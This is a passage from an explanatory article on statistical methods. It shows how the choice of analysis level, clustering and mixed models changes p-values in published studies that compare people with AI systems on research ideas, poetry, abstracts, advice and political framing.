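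That p-value applies to other cases scored by the same four raters. All four scored the AI system higher on average, by 0.64 to 2.34 points. A t-test on these four leads would have 3 degrees of freedom and a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.09, depending on the two middle values. Some of the spread may come from differences between the cases, since the AI system led by 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English. The result is still impressive, but the evidence that other raters would agree is much weaker than the published p-value suggests.

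Differences in preference between judges can also be a finding. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers chose between human and AI excerpts. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the odds of choosing the AI excerpt for quality were 0.13 times the odds of choosing the human one among trained readers, and 1.82 times among general readers. An average over all 544 readers would mostly describe the general readers. Aarts and colleagues recommend adding characteristics of the cluster (here, the reader's training) to the statistical model, because they can explain why the effect varies and increase power.

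### Research ideas from people and an LLM

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how analyses of the same judgments can differ. The team asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each write one idea for a project on prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long superseded, generated thousands of ideas on the same seven topics and ranked them. The team took 49 of its top-ranked ideas, matched by topic to the human ones. For a third condition, a team member chose 49 ideas from the system's output by hand. An LLM rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style so that the writing would not reveal their source.

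79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10. Each reviewer reviewed two to seven ideas, including at least one from a person and one from AI, and each idea had two to four reviewers. The two AI conditions shared 17 ideas, so some reviews count toward both conditions.

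Si and colleagues ran three sets of t-tests and, in an appendix, a mixed model. The table shows the p-values from comparing each AI condition with the human ideas.

| Score and AI condition | By review | By idea | By reviewer | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, AI-ranked | <0.01 | 0.03 | <0.01 | 0.023 |
| Novelty, human-reranked | <0.001 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.003 |
| Excitement, AI-ranked | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.039 |
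| Excitement, human-reranked | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.003 |
| Feasibility, AI-ranked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.307 |
| Feasibility, human-reranked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.561 |
| Effectiveness, AI-ranked | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.027 |
| Effectiveness, human-reranked | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.114 |
| Overall, AI-ranked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.640 |
| Overall, human-reranked | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.056 |

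Reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ideas in every analysis. They also rated AI-ranked AI ideas as more exciting and gave human-reranked AI ideas higher overall scores. Those two differences were significant when analyzed by review or by reviewer, but not by idea.

The analysis by review treats every review as independent, although some reviews share an idea or a reviewer. The analysis by idea averages the reviews of each idea. This accounts for some ideas being better than others, but the averages are still related because a single reviewer could score several ideas. For excitement, switching from the first analysis to the second lowers the lead from 0.64 to 0.62 points and raises the standard error from 0.24 to 0.25, which is enough to move the p-value from 0.04 to 0.08. The lead and standard error change little because each idea had only two or three reviews, and reviewers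 agreed so little that two reviews of the same idea were almost independent. Their agreement was 56 percent on a measure where chance is 50 percent.

The analysis by reviewer is the paired test. It compares each reviewer's average scores in the two conditions, which removes differences in leniency and allows reviewers to differ in how much they prefer one condition to the other. It does not account for several reviewers scoring the same ideas, so one outstanding AI idea could raise the AI average for several reviewers. It also drops reviewers who did not see both conditions, leaving 70 reviewers for the comparison with AI-ranked ideas and 65 for the comparison with human-reranked ones.

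The p-values in the tests by reviewer appear to fall to 0.01 because they are uncorrected, rather than because leniency has been removed. Si and colleagues describe all three sets of tests as having a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, here five. The published means and standard deviations confirm this for the analyses by review and by idea, but the p-values by reviewer don't seem to fit. For AI-ranked ideas, the paired leads of 0.73 in excitement (p = 0.01) and 0.24 in overall score (p = 0.36) imply similar standard errors of about 0.28 and 0.26 if neither p-value is corrected. If both were corrected, the standard errors would be about 0.23 and 0.13, an odd difference for two scores on the same scale from the same reviewers.

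The next table makes the analyses comparable. The p-values by review and by idea are recalculated from the published summaries without the correction. The p-values by reviewer are ranges because the paper rounds them.

| Uncorrected p-value | By review | By idea | By reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement, AI-ranked | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.010 to 0.015 |
| Overall, human-reranked | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.010 to 0.015 |

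The apparent drop from 0.08 or 0.06 to 0.01 therefore comes mostly from the missing correction. With the correction, both p-values by reviewer would be between 0.05 and 0.075, just above the cut-off, as they are in the test by idea. The paired test was also no more precise here. Its standard error for excitement is about 0.28, compared with 0.25 in the test by idea. Each reviewer's difference is based on only a few ideas, and the resulting noise outweighed the benefit of removing differences in leniency between reviewers.

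The mixed model in the appendix has random intercepts for reviewers and ideas, and it lets the average score and the human-AI gap vary by topic. On every score, the estimated variance is larger between reviewers than between ideas, for example 0.80 and 0.41 for novelty. AI-ranked ideas score 0.76 points higher than human ideas on novelty (standard error 0.33), and human-reranked ideas score 0.90 points higher (standard error 0.31).

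These p-values are also not corrected for multiple comparisons. Multiplying them by five would raise the p-value for novelty to about 0.11 for AI-ranked ideas and 0.015 for human-reranked ideas, so the mixed model supports the lead of the human-reranked ideas better than that of the AI-ranked ideas. The model has no random slope for reviewers, but this probably matters little because most reviewers saw only one or two ideas per condition.

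The mixed model finds a significant lead in expected effectiveness for AI-ranked ideas, but this result is hard to believe because its standard error is only 0.14. The naive standard error is 0.22, and removing the estimated reviewer variance would lower it only to about 0.20. The smaller figure more likely reflects a problem with the fit than a real gain in precision. Si and colleagues do not list effectiveness among their main findings.

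### The same ideas after someone carried them out

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of the ideas (19 from people and 24 from AI) to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and wrote short papers on the results. Then 58 blinded reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

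Human ideas now scored higher on every measure, but the statistical significance of that lead depended on whether the test used individual reviews or averages for each idea. Treating each review as independent gave p = 0.01 for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score. Averaging by idea gave p = 0.175 for excitement and overall score and p = 0.266 for effectiveness. Part of the change comes from switching from one-sided to two-sided tests, which doubles a p-value when the difference is in the predicted direction. The rest arises because the four or five reviews of each project are not independent. Si and colleagues concluded that they could not confirm a human lead.

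Comparing each idea's score as a proposal with its score as a finished project gave stronger evidence. Subtracting the proposal score from the project score removes stable differences in quality between ideas, much as the paired test removes differences in leniency between judges.

| Average change after execution | Human ideas | AI ideas | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.01 | −1.05 | 0.025 |
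| Excitement | +0.08 | −1.76 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | −0.05 | −1.88 | 0.003 |
| Overall | −0.63 | −1.98 | 0.004 |

Each idea counts once in these tests. Reviewers had found the AI proposals more novel and exciting, but those judgments predicted the quality of the finished work poorly. Once the experiments were done, scores fell much more for AI ideas than for human ideas, and the AI ideas' earlier lead disappeared. In six AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusion.

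### Poems and abstracts

The choice of analysis made no difference in a study of poetry, *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026). The researchers spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poems. They then asked 50 humanities students and graduates to label six poems each as human or machine-written, three from a pool of 20 by established poets and three from a pool of 18 by the model. Readers labelled the human poems as human 81 out of 150 times and the AI poems as human 78 out of 150 times.

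| Analysis | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic mixed model with random intercepts for reader and poem | Odds ratio 1.08 (0.69 to 1.71) | 0.729 |
| Paired t-test on each reader's difference | 2 percentage points (−10.5 to 14.5) | 0.7485 |

The mixed model estimated the variance between readers and the variance between poems as effectively zero, so it reduced to an ordinary logistic regression. Comparing 81 and 78 out of 150 directly gives the same p-value of 0.73. The paired test has a slightly larger standard error, 6.2 percentage points instead of 5.8, but the 2-point difference between the scores is so small that no reasonable allowance for dependence would change the conclusion. The study could still have missed a modest difference, since it had 80 percent power only for a gap of about 17 points.

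Tohar and colleagues scored each poem by whether the reader labeled it "human". A reader who often chooses that label does so for both kinds of poem, so the habit cancels out when the two kinds are compared, as leniency does. It no longer cancels if researchers score the same judgments as right or wrong, because someone who calls everything human is right about every human poem and wrong about every AI poem.

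In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had eight urologists each read 60 research abstracts, 15 by people and 45 by three LLMs, and judge whether a human or an AI wrote each one. The urologists were right about 62.4 percent of the human abstracts and 49.3 percent of the AI abstracts (p = 0.011). That gap in accuracy measures their tendency to answer "human", not their ability to detect AI. The measure of detection is how much more often they answered "human" for human abstracts (62.4 percent) than for AI ones (50.7 percent).

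The model had random intercepts for reviewer and abstract but no random slope for reviewer. It therefore allowed for some urologists being more accurate overall, but not for some being more inclined than others to answer "human". If they differed in that inclination, the p-value of 0.011 is too small. A paired test on the eight urologists' differences in accuracy, with 7 degrees of freedom, would account for this.

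## Studies that reported more than one analysis

When two analyses of the same data give different p-values, either the estimated difference or its standard error has changed. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 published enough detail to tell which. Two of them collected answers only from AI models, but these are clustered in the same way as people's answers.

### Research guidance from an AI model

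In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-option questions each, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers first stated how likely they thought each option was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and stated the likelihoods again. One group also received a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4.

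The preregistered main analysis was a Welch's t-test on one number per person.

| Measure | With guidance | Without guidance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions correct | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Final log-odds given to the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Change in those log-odds | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

In the second preregistered analysis, a mixed model of the individual answers, people with guidance improved significantly less, by 0.16 (p = 0.010). This gap is almost the same as the 0.17 in the last row of the table, but its standard error is 0.060 instead of about 0.094.

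The smaller standard error is probably too small. The model has a random intercept for each person but no random slope for time, so it assumes that everyone in a group truly improved by the same amount. If that were true, people's average improvements would differ only because of scatter in their individual answers. Based on the model's standard error, the standard deviation of those averages would then be about 0.30, but the published values are 0.46 and 0.51. With that much variation between people, the model's test would give false positives more than 20 percent of the time. The t-tests are therefore more reliable. They support the researchers' main conclusion that the guidance brought no overall benefit, but they don't establish that it did harm.

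In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. Some of the planned mixed models, with random intercepts for people and questions, gave singular fits or failed to converge, so Recchia and colleagues also reported simpler regressions that treated every answer as independent. Both versions ran for five hypotheses and led to the same conclusions. For example, people moved towards the AI model's answer more when it was right, by 0.59 in the simple regression (p = 0.02) and 0.60 in the mixed model (p = 0.03). With four questions per person, even an ICC of 0.10 would give a design effect of only 1.3.

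### Individual answers and majority votes

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people and GPT-5-mini do better together than separately. For each item, their hybrid systems used either the human or the AI answer, depending on how confident each was. People worked unassisted in one version, saw the model's two most likely answers in another, and worked on parts of the question in a third.

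The researchers compared these systems on 122 items where the AI model had low confidence. They fitted one logistic mixed model to individual answers, with three people per item, and another to the majority vote of those three. The table gives the odds of a correct answer relative to people working alone, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Hybrid system | Individual answers | Majority votes |
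|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people | 2.69 (1.75 to 4.12), p < 0.001 | 1.71 (0.83 to 3.55), p = 0.15 |
| People shown two AI answers | 2.80 (1.74 to 4.49), p < 0.001 | 1.57 (0.76 to 3.25), p = 0.23 |
| People given parts of the question | 2.82 (1.80 to 4.42), p < 0.001 | 1.57 (0.76 to 3.25), p = 0.23 |

Majority voting reduces 366 rows per condition to 122 and replaces the accuracy of one person with that of a panel of three. The panel was right 35.2 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for individuals, so a hybrid system had less room to improve on the panel.

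The published intervals make it possible to separate the two effects. For unassisted people, the standard error of the log odds ratio rises from 0.22 to 0.37, close to the factor of √3 expected from having a third as many rows. The result loses significance only because the estimate and the standard error both changed. The p-value would be about 0.008 if the odds ratio had stayed at 2.69 with the larger standard error, and about 0.01 if the odds ratio had fallen to 1.71 with the original standard error.

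A company should look at individual accuracy if it assigns one reviewer to each item, and at majority votes if it uses panels. But the individual-level data seem to include GPT-5-mini's single final answer to each item three times. If so, the hybrid data also contain copies wherever the system chose the AI answer. The regression would count the three copies as separate evidence, even with a random intercept for each item.

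The odds ratios also fit the published accuracies poorly. The AI model alone answered 37.7 percent of these items correctly, well above individual people, but its odds ratio relative to them is only 1.03. Three of the rules for choosing between unassisted people and AI reached 38.5 to 39.3 percent accuracy, barely above AI alone, but the reported odds ratio for that comparison is 2.62. The large individual-level ratios are therefore weak evidence that hybrid systems beat AI. On the full test set of 952 items, the best hybrid system scored 69.3 percent and AI alone 68.9 percent, a difference of about four items. Xu and colleagues describe the gains as modest.

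### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three LLMs for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts represented users from ten countries. Two other LLMs rated each reply from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted from the ratings a value based on survey answers from people in the same country. Across 840 replies, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the surveys (t = 15.65).

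That test treats 840 replies as independent, although they concern only ten dilemmas and ten countries. The gap was 1.85 points in the dilemma about a woman under pressure to give up her career after marriage, but −0.26 in the one about an employee who disagrees with a manager. By country, it ranged from 1.85 in Nigeria to −0.43 in Japan.

As a check, Jeripity Venkata fitted mixed models to 837 replies, with a random intercept for the dilemma, the country or each combination of the two. The intraclass correlation was 0.27 for dilemmas and 0.19 for countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap stayed at about 0.9 points, but its test statistic fell from 10.80 in the original t-test to between 3.86 and 6.81 in the mixed models. The appendix calls the t-test "conservative" with respect to clustering, but it was less conservative than the mixed models because it ignored the clustering.

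Each mixed model allowed for only one kind of grouping. The published ICCs give a rough standard error that allows for dilemmas and countries together:

SE² ≈ s² × (0.27/10 + 0.19/10 + 0.54/n)

where s² is the variance of the gaps and n is the number of replies. The last two columns below use this formula and assume that the ICCs are the same for every LLM.

| LLM | Mean gap | Published t | t allowing for dilemmas and countries | p-value |
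|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 10.84 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 10.80 | 2.9 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 5.66 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.76 | 15.65 | 2.5 | 0.02 |

The main result holds with the larger standard errors, but with much less certainty than a t of 15.65 suggests. Gemini's result no longer holds. The published check could not show this because it reported the average gap for Claude, which was nearly twice as large as Gemini's. The larger standard errors are appropriate because the question in the paper's title covers more than these ten dilemmas and ten countries.

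### Political wording and user biographies

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs adopt the political position implied by a question. Some pairs of questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Other pairs contained opposing assumptions, such as that immigrants contribute to the economy or that they depress wages. The questions covered ten topics, each in up to three countries, for 23 topic-country combinations.

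The preregistered analysis was a paired t-test on the averages for the 23 combinations, run separately for each LLM, type of wording and answer format. All 40 tests were significant. The researchers then ran regressions on individual item scores, with standard errors clustered by topic, and 38 of the 40 effects remained significant.

The two exceptions were the effects of built-in assumptions on multiple-choice answers from Command A and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Command A's estimate was 0.37 points in both analyses, but its standard error rose from 0.14 to 0.22 and its p-value from 0.017 to 0.102. The t-test had treated immigration in Britain and immigration in Australia as independent evidence. The variance of Command A's estimate rose by a factor of about 2.4, close to the maximum of about 2.7 that would result if each topic's effects were identical across countries. GPT-6 Luna's standard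 error hardly changed, so its effects were no more alike within a topic than between topics.

Whether an effect remained significant depended on its consistency across topics as well as its size. Gemini's response to loaded terms in multiple-choice questions was only 0.16 points, but it was consistent across topics and remained significant (p = 0.004). The published p-values appear to come from a normal distribution, which is too lenient with ten topics. Using a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom would still leave the count at 38.

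A separate experiment placed each of 2,700 short user biographies before each of 116 questions, giving about 300,000 answers for most LLMs. The researchers fitted a regression for each of eight LLMs. When they treated every answer as independent, 156 of the 176 coefficients were significant. When they clustered by question and by biography, 28 of those were no longer significant (18 for race, six for age and four for education), and one age coefficient became significant.

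All 16 coefficients for the user's stated ideology remained significant, although their standard errors grew 8 to 19 times, compared with a median of 2.8 times for all coefficients. They remained significant because they were large, at 0.16 to 0.90 points, while no race coefficient exceeded 0.22. A likely reason for the large increase in standard errors is that the effect of ideology varies greatly from question to question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues instead attribute it to everyone with the same biography having the same ideology, but this explanation is less likely because the same is true of race and age.

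### The average person and the typical person

In the next case, both analyses found a difference between human and AI conversation partners, but its apparent size varied greatly between them. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 608 Americans to choose between two unpleasant tasks. One was a three-minute conversation about immigration with a supporter of the opposing political party, either a real person or an AI chatbot playing the part. The other was reflecting on their own death. A program adjusted the length of the reflection after each choice to find the point at which the participant had no preference between the two tasks.

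| Summary | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the per-person indifference points | 9.65 minutes | 5.06 minutes |
| Median of the per-person indifference points | 3.38 minutes | 3.00 minutes |
| Indifference point in a mixed model of 6,178 choices | 3.00 minutes | 2.75 minutes |

The preregistered regression on the per-person figures, which is equivalent to a t-test, gave a gap of 4.6 minutes (p < 0.001). The mixed model gave a gap of a quarter of a minute. In the mixed model, choices also changed more gradually with the length of the reflection when the partner was human.

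The gaps differ because a minority of participants would endure a very long reflection to avoid a human partner. They raise the mean but hardly affect the median or the midpoint of the mixed model. The article gives 9.65 minutes as the indifference point of the "typical participant" matched with a human, but that figure is the mean. The mean is the right figure for estimating the total reluctance in a population, while the median or the mixed model is better for predicting how one ordinary participant will react.

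### What these comparisons suggest

Effects that were large relative to their uncertainty stayed significant when the analysis changed, but weaker ones often didn't. When both analyses estimated the same quantity, the estimates were nearly equal, so significance depended on the standard error. When the estimates differed a lot, the analyses had estimated different quantities, such as one for a single person and one for a panel of three. The earlier cases fit this pattern too. AI research ideas scored higher on novelty in every analysis, while their lead in overall score depended on the unit of analysis. The recalculated lead of four chatbots disappeared when each chatbot counted once.

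This pattern comes from a small, selective group of studies. Authors choose which checks to publish and may be more willing to publish one that supports the main result. If a check overturns the result, they may replace the main analysis or drop the claim, and readers will never see the disagreement. Published comparisons therefore probably exaggerate how often the choice of analysis makes no difference.

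Agreement between two analyses is also not very reassuring if both leave out the same source of random variation. In the cultural audit, all the mixed models supported the main result, but none included both dilemmas and countries as separate sources of variation.

### Choosing an analysis after seeing the data

An analyst who can choose between levels of analysis after seeing the results has two chances to find a significant difference. If both tests are valid and there is no true difference, at least one will be significant at the 5 percent level about 7 percent of the time when their test statistics have a correlation of 0.9, and about 9 percent of the time when the correlation is 0.5. Choosing does much more harm when one of the tests is invalid, as the naive regression is.

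Analysts can also choose which people to include. Recchia and colleagues recruited their freelancers in two waves, with different instructions and pay. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those who received guidance did significantly worse on all three measures (p-values from 0.018 to 0.029). Among the 39 people in the second wave, guidance made no significant difference (p-values from 0.54 to 0.87). Reporting only the first wave would have made guidance look clearly harmful. However, the effect of guidance on improvement did not differ significantly between the waves (p ≈ 0.16, based on the published figures). The researchers reported both waves and labelled the split as exploratory.

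Choosing a different test at the same level can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether a conversation with a chatbot playing a Republican made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans a week later. The effect was not significant in the preregistered analysis (p = 0.16), but a test on ranks, which the researchers adopted because many ratings were near zero, gave p = 0.009. Their reason is sensible, and because the article reports both results, readers can see that significance depends on the choice of test.

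Preregistration limits this freedom if it is specific enough. A human-AI study should preregister the unit of analysis, how each unit's score is calculated, the random terms, what happens if the model does not fit, and which result is the main one. Recchia and colleagues specified their t-tests, the full equation of the mixed model and the conditions for switching to a simpler one, so readers know that the p-values of 0.09 to 0.19 take priority over the 0.010. But preregistration does not make an analysis correct, and this mixed model lacked a random slope in both the plan and the paper.

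Researchers can also help by reporting results at both levels, with an estimate and a standard error for each. Two p-values alone don't show whether the size of the gap changed or only its uncertainty. Sharing the individual scores, labeled by item and by person or run, lets others try analyses that the original researchers didn't consider. Jeripity Venkata published every reply and rating, so anyone can replace the rough calculation above with a model that includes both dilemmas and countries. Random ID numbers are enough to show which scores came from the same human participant.

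Many human-AI comparisons provide too little detail for such checks. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines (measurements of human performance for comparison with AI) in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. They recommend a checklist that covers baseline design, participant recruitment, answer collection, analysis and documentation.
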